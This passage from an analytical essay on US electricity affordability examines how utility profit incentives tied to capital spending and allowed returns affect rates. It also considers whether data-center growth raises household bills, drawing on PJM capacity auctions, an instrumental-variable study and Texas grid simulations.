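Comparing year-to-year changes removes much of this shared trend. The R² between changes in capital spending and changes in residential prices is only about 0.35. With nine pairs of years, a relationship that weak could be due to chance. The largest price increase, about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, came in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up natural gas prices.

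The line through PowerLines' price chart is also much too steep to measure how one year's spending affects that year's prices. Each additional $10 billion of annual capital spending corresponds to a price increase of about 0.54 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under the assumptions of the $1 billion example, $10 billion of new assets would cost customers $1.15 billion in the first year, or less than 0.03 cents for each of the roughly 4.06 trillion kilowatt-hours Americans used in 2025.

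The two numbers differ by a factor of almost 20, partly because customers pay for assets that utilities built over several decades, while the chart matches each price with only one year's spending. Years of rising investment can add up to a large price increase, but the chart doesn't separate the effect of investment from higher fuel costs, wages and everything else in the price. Extending its line to the $271 billion a year in the new plans would give a residential price of about 21 cents, but there is no good reason to trust that forecast.

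Another problem with the correlation between spending and rate requests (R² of 0.81) is that it combines data from two sources. Nine of the ten points come from RRA, but the 2025 point comes from PowerLines and includes the $9 billion Florida request. Using RRA's total would lower that point from about $31 billion to $22 billion. The 2025 point has a large effect on the slope of the line because spending was higher that year than in any other year in the chart.

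Requests also dipped in 2024 even though capital spending rose, which can happen because utilities file rate cases every few years and often ask to recover money they spent earlier. The total can also change a lot depending on which large companies file. Even if requests tracked capital spending perfectly, they would not show how much customers pay, because regulators approve only part of what utilities ask for and some charges never go through a rate case.

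A better test would track individual utilities over time, comparing growth in each one's rate base with later changes in its approved rates, excluding fuel and accounting for changes in sales. If utilities whose rate bases grew faster later raised their rates more than similar utilities, that would be much stronger evidence than ten national averages.

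## Why utilities profit from capital spending and what restrains it

A larger rate base makes a utility's shareholders richer only if the commission allows a return on equity above the cost of equity, which is the return shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation and raises half the money from shareholders. They would have accepted a 7.7 percent return, but the commission allows 9.7 percent. The extra 2 points bring them $1 million in the first year and less each year after that as the substation depreciates. Over 40 years, the extra payments are worth about $9 million in today's money, so the shareholders' $50 million investment is worth about $59 million. If shareholders required 10.7 percent, the project would cost them about $3.6 million, and the utility would have a reason to build as little as it could.

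Operating savings are usually worth much less to shareholders. A utility that cuts its maintenance costs by $1 million a year keeps the savings only until its next rate case, perhaps three years later, when the commission sets rates to match the lower costs and the savings go to customers.

A utility can also use the savings to build more without raising bills at first. At the rates in the $1 billion example, cutting operating costs by $1 million a year offsets what customers would pay in the first year for about $8.7 million of new equipment. Patricia Poppe, the chief executive of Pacific Gas & Electric, was presumably describing this when she said, in a remark PowerLines quotes, that a utility can "raise profits and lower rates all at the same time".

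### The Averch-Johnson effect

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out the consequences of this incentive in 1962. In their model, a monopoly produces its output with capital and labor. Capital costs it r percent a year and labor costs w per unit. The regulator lets the company earn up to s percent on its capital, which is more than r but less than an unregulated monopoly would earn. The company then maximizes its profit by choosing a mix of capital and labor that satisfies:

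Marginal product of capital ÷ marginal product of labor = [r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] ÷ w

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the regulator's limit binds. A company that minimized its costs would set the same ratio equal to r ÷ w. Because s is greater than r, the regulated company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is, and uses too much of it for the amount it produces.

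Suppose a utility can provide the same service in two ways, ignoring depreciation and tax. Its capital costs 7 percent a year, and the commission allows it to earn 9 percent.

| | Less capital | More capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ($ million) | 100 | 140 |
| Operating costs per year ($ million) | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Actual cost per year, with capital at 7% ($ million) | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Customers' payments per year, with capital at 9% ($ million) | 19.0 | 20.6 |
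| Profit beyond what investors require ($ million) | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The second option wastes $0.8 million a year, but the utility prefers it because it earns $0.8 million more in excess profit. Customers pay for both the waste and the extra profit.

The model assumes that the regulator enforces the limit continuously and accepts all the capital the company buys. In practice, commissions sometimes disallow spending, and regulatory lag weakens the bias toward capital. Riders and formula rates shorten that lag, which brings actual regulation closer to the model.

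### Evidence on allowed returns

Whether the effect matters in practice depends on how far allowed returns exceed the cost of equity, which nobody can observe directly. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, estimated the gap using rate cases from 1980 to 2022 for all major US electricity and gas utilities. They calculated each company's cost of equity with the capital asset pricing model:

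Cost of equity = risk-free rate + (beta × market risk premium)

The risk-free rate is usually the yield on government bonds. Beta measures how much a share moves with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. In the central estimate, allowed returns were generally 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades. Assumptions more favorable to utilities reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2 points. Allowed returns in the United States were up to 4 points higher than in the United Kingdom, where utilities still attracted investors.

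The estimated cost of equity depends heavily on the inputs. With a Treasury yield of 4.5 percent, a beta of 0.7 and a premium of 5 points give a cost of equity of 8.0 percent. A beta of 0.9 and a premium of 6 points give 9.9 percent. Regulators allowed electric utilities an average of 9.84 percent in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). The current gap between the allowed return and the cost of equity could therefore be anywhere from about zero to almost 2 points.

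Utilities' defenders also dispute the method. An article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, points out that the model has long underestimated the cost of equity for shares with low betas, which utilities typically have. Mondaq's *The Decoupling of Treasury Yields and the Cost of Equity* argues that investors can demand a larger premium for risk when Treasury yields fall, so allowed returns need not fall as far as yields do.

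That account is plausible for the years after the 2008 financial crisis but less convincing over several decades. Research by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, as reported by Carnegie Mellon University, found that the gap between allowed returns and Treasury yields had grown from about 3 percentage points in 1980 to nearly 7 by the late 2010s. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found little change in utilities' credit ratings over a similar period, so the business had probably not become much riskier.

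They also found that allowed returns rise faster after Treasury yields increase than they fall after yields decrease. This may be partly because utilities choose when to file rate cases. Each additional year between cases was associated with a gap about 0.14 points larger, which suggests companies wait longer when their existing terms are generous. Some of that correlation could arise because yields mostly fell during the period, so a longer wait gave the gap more time to widen.

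To test whether higher returns lead to more investment, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared changes in each utility's gap from one rate case to the next with changes in its capital. A 1-point increase in the gap led to about 3.4 percent more capital, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 6 percent. Most of the clear effect was in local distribution. Total operating costs did not rise significantly, as the Averch-Johnson model would predict. In the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026, they put the effect at 2 to 4 percent.

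This is better evidence than the national correlations PowerLines presents, because it follows the same companies over time. It still doesn't fully establish the cause, because a state that wants more construction might allow a higher return to attract investment. The data also don't separate new equipment from equipment a utility bought from another company.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year (range $3 billion to $11 billion). Most of that comes from the extra return itself, and only a small part from the extra capital. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local control of energy, gives a figure of up to $50 billion a year in *5 Tactics to Fight Utility Rates*. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the $7 billion is an average over three decades in which the rate base was mostly smaller. Still,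 $50 billion would require a gap near the top of the plausible range.

The profit incentive does not explain the recent jump in spending plans well. An allowed return of 9.84 percent is about 5.3 percentage points above a Treasury yield of 4.5 percent, a smaller margin than in the late 2010s. By this measure, the incentive to build has weakened even as planned spending has grown. Excess returns may explain why utilities respond so eagerly to new demand and choose expensive ways to meet it.

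### Earnings targets and how utilities raise the money

Utilities tell investors how quickly they expect earnings per share to grow, and they base that forecast mainly on their capital plans. When AEP announced its $72 billion plan, it raised its annual growth target from 6–8 percent to 7–9 percent. At the new rate, earnings per share would be 40 to 54 percent higher after five years.

Good (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that many companies, like AEP, extended or raised their earnings forecasts in early 2026 while increasing their capital plans. Analysts at Barclays put typical earnings growth at close to 8 percent a year. Avista and NorthWestern, which expected less new load, forecast 4 to 6 percent, and analysts at KeyBanc noted that both companies' shares were cheap compared with those of other utilities.

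If allowed returns only matched the cost of equity, expanding the rate base would not make existing shares more valuable. Investors' preference for fast-growing utilities suggests that they expect returns above the cost of equity. But they may also prefer these utilities because growing demand can make it easier for a company to get its costs approved.

A utility can't pay for a large plan from its own income. For example, a company with a $10 billion rate base, half of it financed with equity, might invest $1.4 billion in a year. Customers' payments for depreciation provide $400 million. At a 9.7 percent return on equity, the company earns $485 million, and if it pays out 60 percent as dividends, it has $194 million left. It must raise the remaining $806 million. To keep the same balance of debt and equity, it borrows $500 million and sells $306 million of new shares.

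The company's rate base grows by 10 percent, and its profits eventually grow by the same percentage. Earnings per share grow more slowly because the company has sold new shares. If the stock trades at twice the value of shareholders' investment on the company's books, earnings per share rise by about 6.7 percent. If it trades at book value, the company must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and earnings per share rise by only about 3.7 percent. A utility that promises fast growth therefore depends on a high share price, and it needs a steady supply of projects to keep that price up.

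### The utilities' defense

Utilities reply that the grid needs the spending. *Electric Utility Distribution Costs*, a Berkeley Lab study by Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), found that 20 of 22 utilities planned to spend more on managing their existing distribution systems than on expanding capacity. Much of the planned work replaces equipment or makes it safer and more reliable.

Some of the same study's findings support the critics. Adjusted for inflation, distribution spending has grown about four times as fast since 2014 as in the previous 20 years, although national demand was almost flat. Annual capital spending on distribution rose by $27.6 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for operations and maintenance. This pattern could result from utilities preferring capital spending or from a lot of old equipment reaching the end of its life at about the same time.

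Publicly owned utilities, which have no shareholders, offer a rough comparison. From 2019 to 2024, their average prices fell 8.7 percent after inflation, while average prices at investor-owned utilities rose 2 percent. The difference can't all be due to the profit motive. For example, investor-owned companies serve most of California, where wildfires have been very expensive.

Bill Carlin, an Eversource executive, told a panel that customers are "equally harmed if we underspend" because a neglected system costs more to fix later (Hale, 2026). This is a good argument for maintaining the grid, but it doesn't show that any particular plan is the right size. If allowed returns are too high, shareholders gain more from overspending than from underspending.

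*Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026), from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the current system, argues that cutting returns could raise utilities' financing costs. It also notes that allowed returns have fallen over two decades. Regulators raised the return in 20 of 69 rate cases since 2020. Critics mostly argue that returns have fallen less than the cost of capital, which these figures do not disprove.

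The borrowing argument is weaker for small cuts than for large ones. For the company with a $10 billion rate base, cutting the return on equity by 1 point saves customers about $67 million a year, including tax. The interest rate on all $5 billion of its debt would have to rise by 1.3 points to cancel that saving, and existing bonds would keep their old rates until the company refinanced them.

A much larger cut could backfire. A bill in Pennsylvania would cap the return on equity at 2 points above the 10-year Treasury yield, or about 6.5 percent. Electric utilities have recently paid about 4.5 percent on their debt, so shareholders would get only 2 points more for taking considerably more risk. The cap looks too low, because both sets of assumptions used above give a higher cost of equity. If shareholders also thought it was too low, utilities would have trouble selling stock to fund necessary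 work.

The Constitution also limits how much regulators can restrict a utility's revenue. In *Bluefield* (1923) and *Hope* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a utility must have the chance to earn a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risks. Kreis (2026) explains in *Straight Talk About Affordability* that a commission can't reduce a justified revenue requirement from $500 million to $400 million just because customers are struggling. But *Hope* does not prescribe a formula, so commissions have a lot of discretion over what is reasonable.

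Utilities also point out that regulators review their spending. Scrutiny seems to help. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions allowed returns about 0.3 points lower in fully litigated cases than in settled ones. But much of the review comes after construction. *The Black Box of Utility Capital Expenditure* (2026), from the left-wing Climate and Community Institute, calls for commissions to intervene before utilities set their capital plans. That would address the timing, though commissions would need more engineers and accountants to do it well.

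### Cheaper alternatives to new equipment

The amount of power a line can safely carry depends on how hot the line gets, and utilities have traditionally set the limit by assuming hot, still weather. Dynamic line ratings, one of the grid-enhancing technologies, use sensors and weather data to identify when wind or cold air is cooling the line enough for it to carry more. Other devices shift power from a full line to one with spare capacity.

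The research group RMI estimated in 2024 that such technologies could let 6.6 gigawatts of new wind, solar and storage connect to the grid in five states in PJM's region by 2027. The technologies are less useful where no line exists, and they don't make an old line last longer. The extra capacity from dynamic ratings can also disappear on a hot, windless afternoon, when people most need power for air conditioning.

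Utilities can earn a return on these devices, but it is small. At a 9.7 percent return, $1 million of sensors earns shareholders about $48,500 in the first year, while a $50 million line rebuild earns them $2.4 million. Treating capital and operating spending alike would not remove this difference, because the sensors and the rebuild both already count as capital spending.

Energy efficiency programs pay for things like insulation and better air conditioners. Berkeley Lab found in 2021 that programs from 2010 to 2018 had cost utilities and other administrators an average of 2.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved. That excludes what customers spent, but it is still low compared with the cost of electricity from most new power plants. The savings come slowly from thousands of buildings, so they can postpone a substation in a growing suburb more easily than free up 1,200 megawatts for a single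 data center. Efficiency also reduces sales, which lowers a utility's profits between rate cases. Many states address this with decoupling, which adjusts rates so that revenue does not depend on sales.

Flexible demand means customers use less power, or use it at a different time, when electricity is in short supply. A utility might pay households to let it delay charging their cars for two hours. In a 2023 study for Google, the consulting firm Brattle estimated that a utility could meet peak demand with flexible demand for $43 per kilowatt a year, compared with $99 for a gas plant built to run at peak times.

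Large customers can do the same. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimates that the existing US system could supply 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. This is an upper estimate for many places because the study did not model the limits of individual transmission lines. Flexible demand also works better for a shortage of a few hours than for a cold spell of several days, and someone still has to generate the electricity the new customers use the rest of the time.

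All three options mainly replace equipment that utilities would otherwise build to meet higher peak demand. They do little about rotten poles or 96-year-old lines. Since most distribution plans focus on the existing system, the options could probably save more on power plants and transmission than on local wires.

### Changing the incentive

The most direct reform is to set allowed returns closer to the cost of equity. Vermont uses a formula that adjusts the return on equity by about half of any change in Treasury yields. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns nationally were up to 1 percentage point higher than a similar rule would have produced. A formula also removes the benefit of delaying a rate case, but it doesn't correct a starting return that is too high.

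Mark Ellis, a former strategy chief at Sempra who now criticizes the industry, goes further in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025). MarketClear, where Ellis is a principal, proposes auctions in which investors compete to supply equity at the lowest return. Real bids would replace the argument over betas. The auctions could fail if few investors took part, or if they demanded extra compensation for an unfamiliar arrangement.

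Another approach lets utilities profit from avoiding construction. In 2014, New York regulators approved a $200 million program for Con Edison to reduce demand in parts of Brooklyn and Queens and postpone a substation that would have cost about $1 billion. Con Edison could earn a return on the program's costs, with a bonus for good results, and the program did postpone the substation. But such a large difference in cost is unusual, and a utility that earns a bonus for avoiding a project has a reason to exaggerate its expected cost.

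Since 2013, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has set each network company an allowance covering almost all its spending and added a fixed share of what the company spends to its asset base. If that share is 70 percent, a company that spends £10 million adds £7 million to the base, whether it buys a transformer or pays customers to use less electricity. Companies that spend less than their allowance share the savings with customers.

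The UK's National Audit Office concluded in 2020 that companies had provided good service under this system, but that Ofgem had set targets that were too easy to beat, so customers paid more than necessary. Removing the preference for capital made it more important to set the allowance accurately, which is hard because companies know more than Ofgem about what their work should cost.

Performance rules can also reward or penalize specific outcomes. In Illinois, Ameren's utility earns a lower return on its distribution assets if it misses standards for the frequency and length of outages. The penalty protects customers from neglect, but it could encourage more capital spending if new equipment is the easiest way to meet the standards.

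More states may try such reforms. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, ordered a study of the utility business model in January 2026, and consultants delivered the first part in July (Patel, Mettetal et al., 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026) lists performance-based regulation as a medium-term option, and changes to returns, depreciation and charges for unfinished projects as quicker ones. It warns that all of them involve "important tradeoffs".

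### Political pressure on bills and profits

Executives at all 51 companies discussed affordability on their earnings calls, but discussing it does not by itself restrain spending. Joi Harris, who runs DTE, called affordability "the governor for our growth plans", but a few months later DTE asked Michigan regulators for around $500 million more.

Some regulators have limited what utilities can earn or charge. California cut the allowed returns of all its major electricity and gas utilities in December 2025, although S&P Global notes that those returns remain above the national average. Connecticut regulators ordered rate cuts at two gas companies in September 2026 after a long legal fight (Moritz, 2026, *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts*). Wisconsin's commission gave We Energies a smaller rate increase than it wanted and limited its profits on cost overruns (Kiefer,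 2026, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*). The limit on overruns addresses the incentive to spend most directly, because without it a utility can earn a return on the extra cost of a project it managed badly.

These decisions have not lowered returns nationally. The 9.84 percent average for early 2026 was the same as for all of 2025. Excluding riders, the average rose from 9.77 to 9.79 percent. Utilities that filed new cases in early 2026 asked for 10.46 percent on average, according to ScottMadden (2026), a consulting firm. *Two of Texas’ biggest investor-owned utilities record a big boost in profits* (2026), from the Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities, reports that Oncor's profits rose 65 percent in the second quarter and those of CenterPoint's Texas business rose 43 percent. Both had recently won higher returns on equity.

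Rate freezes are more visible but do less to limit construction. In 2025, Georgia's commission froze Georgia Power's base rates through 2028 but let the utility seek to recover storm costs separately. Georgia Power's parent, Southern, has since raised its capital plan. A freeze can hurt a utility by delaying its return on new equipment, but the utility can still add that equipment to its rate base at the next rate case. Customers may then face several years of increases at once.

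Credit rating agencies disagree about how serious the pressure is. Fitch lowered its outlook for the sector to "deteriorating" in June 2026, citing affordability and regulators' resistance to rate increases. A month earlier, S&P Global Ratings had raised its outlook from negative to stable, as Hale reported.

The November 2026 elections increased the pressure. Energy affordability was a top concern for voters, according to *Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress* (DiGangi, 2026). Days later, Ann Rendahl, president of the national association of state utility regulators, told colleagues that newly elected leaders and customers were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches" (Howland, 2026, *Inside the ‘pressure cooker’*).

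Executives responded by talking less about data centers and more about affordability, as Lutz found, but there is little sign yet that they will build less. Duke is keeping its $103 billion plan (Penrod 2026, *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*). Utilities could still change their plans in 2027. Governors in most states appoint commissioners to fixed terms, so many newly elected governors will have to wait for vacancies before they can change who decides rate cases.

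## Whether data centers raise or lower other customers' bills

The Edison Electric Institute claims that new investment will lower customers' costs. This can be true even when a utility spends billions of dollars to serve data centers, but only if the data centers pay more than it costs to serve them.

### When higher sales lower the average rate

Suppose a utility has total costs of C dollars a year and sells Q kilowatt-hours, so its average rate is C ÷ Q. Data centers add ΔC to its costs and ΔQ to its sales. The average rate falls if:

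(C + ΔC) ÷ (Q + ΔQ) < C ÷ Q

Multiplying out and canceling the term that appears on both sides gives:

ΔC ÷ ΔQ < C ÷ Q

In other words, each added kilowatt-hour has to cost less than the existing average.

A hypothetical utility with costs of $5 billion a year and sales of 50 billion kilowatt-hours charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving them costs $0.6 billion a year, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average falls to 9.3 cents. If the utility has to build so much that serving them costs $1.5 billion, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The average stays at 10 cents if serving them costs $1 billion.

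Household bills can rise even when a utility's average rate falls. Data centers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do, partly because they take power at high voltage and make little use of local wires. If they pay 5 cents in the cheaper case, they contribute $0.5 billion toward $0.6 billion of new costs. Other customers cover the remaining $0.1 billion, so their rate rises to 10.2 cents even though the utility's average has fallen. If the data centers pay 7 cents, other customers' rate falls to 9.8 cents.

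FirstEnergy's figures give a rough idea of the real cost of supplying a data center. Its planned $2.5 billion gas plant in West Virginia could supply a 1-gigawatt data center with a 20 percent reserve, and the transmission would cost about $250 million. At the rates in the earlier $1 billion example, customers would pay about $315 million for the plant and lines in the first year. A data center running at 80 percent of its maximum would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which works out to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If fuel adds 3 cents, the total is 7.5 cents.

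Americans paid an average of about 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, so growth in demand can still lower the average rate at current construction costs. Other customers are much less certain to benefit, because a large industrial customer may not pay much more than 7.5 cents.

### How data centers affect market prices

These examples assume that the cost of serving existing customers stays the same. That is roughly true when a utility owns its power plants, because an old plant doesn't become more expensive to own when a data center opens. But many utilities and retailers buy electricity in wholesale markets, which generally pay every plant the price of the most expensive one needed at the time. If a data center makes the grid operator use a costlier plant, the price rises for all the electricity in the market, including what households were already using.

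Suppose the other customers in the example buy their 50 billion kilowatt-hours at a wholesale price of 4 cents, and demand from the data centers raises that price to 4.4 cents. Those customers pay $200 million more. Even if the data centers pay $100 million more than they cost to serve, the other customers are still $100 million worse off, and their rate rises to 10.2 cents. This can happen even if the data centers pay for every line and substation they need, because the extra $200 million goes to the owners of existing power plants.

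Higher prices should eventually attract new plants, which bring prices down again. How long customers pay more depends on how quickly developers can build.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The grid operator PJM is an example of how expensive the wait can be. It runs a capacity market, which pays power plant owners to have their plants available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak for a year starting in June, adds a reserve, and invites owners to offer their plants. It accepts the cheapest offers first and normally pays every accepted plant the same price. Electricity suppliers pay the cost and pass it on to their customers.

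The prices and reserves in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) show a sudden change.

| Year starting in June | Price ($ per megawatt per day) | Total cost ($ billion) | Reserve bought | Target reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34.13 | 2.2 | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
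| 2027 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

A household responsible for 3 kilowatts of the capacity requirement would pay less than $3 a month at the 2024 price and about $30 at the 2028 price. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive expected the monthly charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

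PJM points out that customers pay less than the total cost in the table because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. New Jersey has little of this protection. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the state's utility regulator, reports that average electricity bills rose 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

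#### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). That is 38 percent of the total, or about $11 of the household's $30 a month. Over the last four auctions, the company attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to data centers, or 46 percent, btw.media reported.

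These figures also imply that the four auctions would have cost $34.2 billion without data centers. That is about $8.6 billion a year, almost four times the cost for 2024. Data centers are a major reason for the increase in auction costs, but there are others, such as a change in how PJM rates the reliability of power plants. That change took effect with the 2025 auction year and reduced the capacity plants could offer.

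A price cap has probably reduced the share that the monitor attributes to data centers. The cap, which came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set the price in the latest auction. PJM estimates that without it, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total would have been $29.7 billion. The monitor's figures imply that the auction would have cost $10.1 billion without data centers. If so, data centers would have added nearly $20 billion without the cap.

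The monitor estimated that the cap also saved customers $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions, Utility Dive reported. PJM warns that capping prices can discourage investment. But in its simulation, removing the cap from the latest auction raised the cost by $13.3 billion and secured only 77 more megawatts. The simulation kept owners' offers the same, so it doesn't show how many plants developers would build if they expected high prices to last.

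Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's model of the region's needs cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the US grid. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because any unneeded capacity PJM buys costs more when data centers have already made capacity scarce.

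Capacity is also only part of the wholesale bill. PJM's wholesale costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August, and data center load made up 9 percent of that total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The capacity figures alone would therefore exaggerate data centers' share of the bill.

#### Why high prices have not brought enough new plants

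The latest auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, even though the price was more than 11 times the price for 2024. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts, and most of the money went to plants that already existed.

Lahvis and colleagues attribute the weak response to slow permits, a shortage of equipment and the auction's design. The auction sets a price for one year, but investors in a new gas plant need decades to recover their money. They don't know how many data centers will be built or what the auction rules will be in a few years. PJM blamed the previous auction's shortfall on the "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain problems.

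PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030. It buys capacity in advance, so customers can pay higher prices because of data centers that are never built. The monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They argued that going ahead could unnecessarily cost customers billions of dollars.

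The monitor wants new data centers to bring their own new power plants. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor thinks this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, although existing data centers would still affect prices. PJM could also buy power for new data centers separately, through 15-year contracts.

PJM has had trouble arranging even a one-time purchase of extra supplies. It planned to start taking offers on 30 September, but federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*.

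### What happened to rates before 2025

Research on earlier years is more encouraging for the industry. Berkeley Lab's 2025 study found that states with growing electricity use tended to have smaller price increases than other states. This fits the idea that growth spreads fixed costs over more sales, but it doesn't establish the cause, because companies would also prefer to build data centers in states where they expected electricity to stay cheap.

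Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects where data centers locate but has no other effect on electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables often follow those highways and data centers need the cables.

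The researchers first used highway length to predict how much data center capacity each state would add, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower residential electricity prices. They accounted for population, economic output, household electricity use, region and year. The data covered 48 states from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers.

In the main estimate, 10 percent more data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.35 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. But they get that figure by applying their estimate for the whole decade to data center growth in its second half. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large and implies a reduction of about 3 percent.

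Other versions of the analysis found much smaller effects or none. In a comparison of each state with itself over time, without the highway data, 10 percent more capacity lowered prices by only about 0.03 percent. A comparison of changes from one year to the next found no effect, even with the highway data. The paper suggests that the savings take time to appear, which is plausible because utilities change their rates only every few years.

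The 1947 highway plan never changes, so the main estimate compares different states in the same region rather than the same state before and after data centers arrived. States with more highway may have cheaper electricity for other reasons that population and economic output don't capture, such as more land for power plants or easier access to fuel. We also learn very little about Texas, California, New York and Florida from this comparison, because the study treats each as its own region.

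The study found some evidence that households have not generally subsidized business growth. Within states, when electricity sales to businesses were 10 percent higher, utilities collected about 1 percent less from households for the same household use. A subsidy would more likely have raised what households paid. This is only a correlation, though, and it covers all businesses rather than data centers alone.

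Data centers use more than 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, but the state's rates rose by about the average amount over the period. California's rates rose much more, though it added relatively few data centers.

Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electric companies, but the study includes its weaker results alongside the main one. The results make it unlikely that data centers caused a large increase in household rates nationally before 2025, but they are much less convincing as evidence that data centers lowered rates.

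It also ends too early to cover PJM's price increase, which took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and so could building infrastructure for data centers that use less power than expected. Their estimates leave out the effect on the national price of natural gas, which they expect was small because generating power for data centers accounted for only about 2 percent of US gas use in 2024.

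### Two models of Texas

The main Texas grid has no capacity market. Power plants there earn most of their money by selling electricity, so prices can rise steeply when supplies are short.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oregon State University and a federal laboratory simulated what would happen if companies completed 371 announced data center projects in Texas by 2030, which together would need up to 38.9 gigawatts. They used a model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to serve the projects. They compared electricity prices from May to October with and without the data centers, using weather from 2019 to 2023.

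With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. That added 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs. Strengthening the transmission network cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, and added another 0.52 cents. The total increase of 1.64 cents would add about $15 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

Wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase, so most of it would remain even if data centers paid for all the new transmission. The location of new power plants mattered more. When the model allowed gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, mainly because wholesale prices rose less. When the formula for dividing transmission costs left out data centers, the increase grew to 1.87 cents.

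If only some of the 371 projects went ahead, the effect on prices would not shrink proportionally. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, or 60 percent of the original figure. Once a market needs new plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, and existing plants receive those prices too.

The exact figures are uncertain. Across the five weather years, the total increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. When Zhou and colleagues included Texas's rules for pricing scarce reserves, the wholesale part alone was 0.81 cents in 2023 and between 2.34 and 2.89 cents in the other years. The model also leaves out winter and forecasting errors, and uses an artificial version of the transmission network. The researchers say the results are not forecasts of actual bills.

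The transmission figure may be too high because it appears to cover only the cost of new equipment. In the model, data centers pay about 30 percent of that cost. If they paid the same share of existing transmission costs, other customers would save about $300 million for every $1 billion that Texas already spends each year. This is the fixed-cost spreading that utilities describe, and it could offset much of the 0.52 cents, but it would not affect wholesale prices.

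Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) used a much simpler model in *AI for AI*. It leaves out the layout of the grid and sets one average price that balances supply and demand. Data centers start with 8 gigawatts of demand and add 6 gigawatts a year, while other demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows by 3 percent a year. If nobody adds supply, the wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years.

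Data centers cause only part of that increase. Under the model's formula, the price would reach about $40 without them because other demand would still grow. The model assumes that customers respond very strongly to prices. At close to $60, customers other than data centers would use less than a third of the electricity they would want at $30. Households are unlikely to cut back that much when the wholesale part of their bill rises by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a real shortage would probably push prices higher.

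But supply is unlikely to stay flat for ten years. When the model adds about 5.8 gigawatts a year, in line with recent construction, the average price in 2031 is only $33.43. The forecast of doubling is best read as a warning about what would happen if construction stopped.

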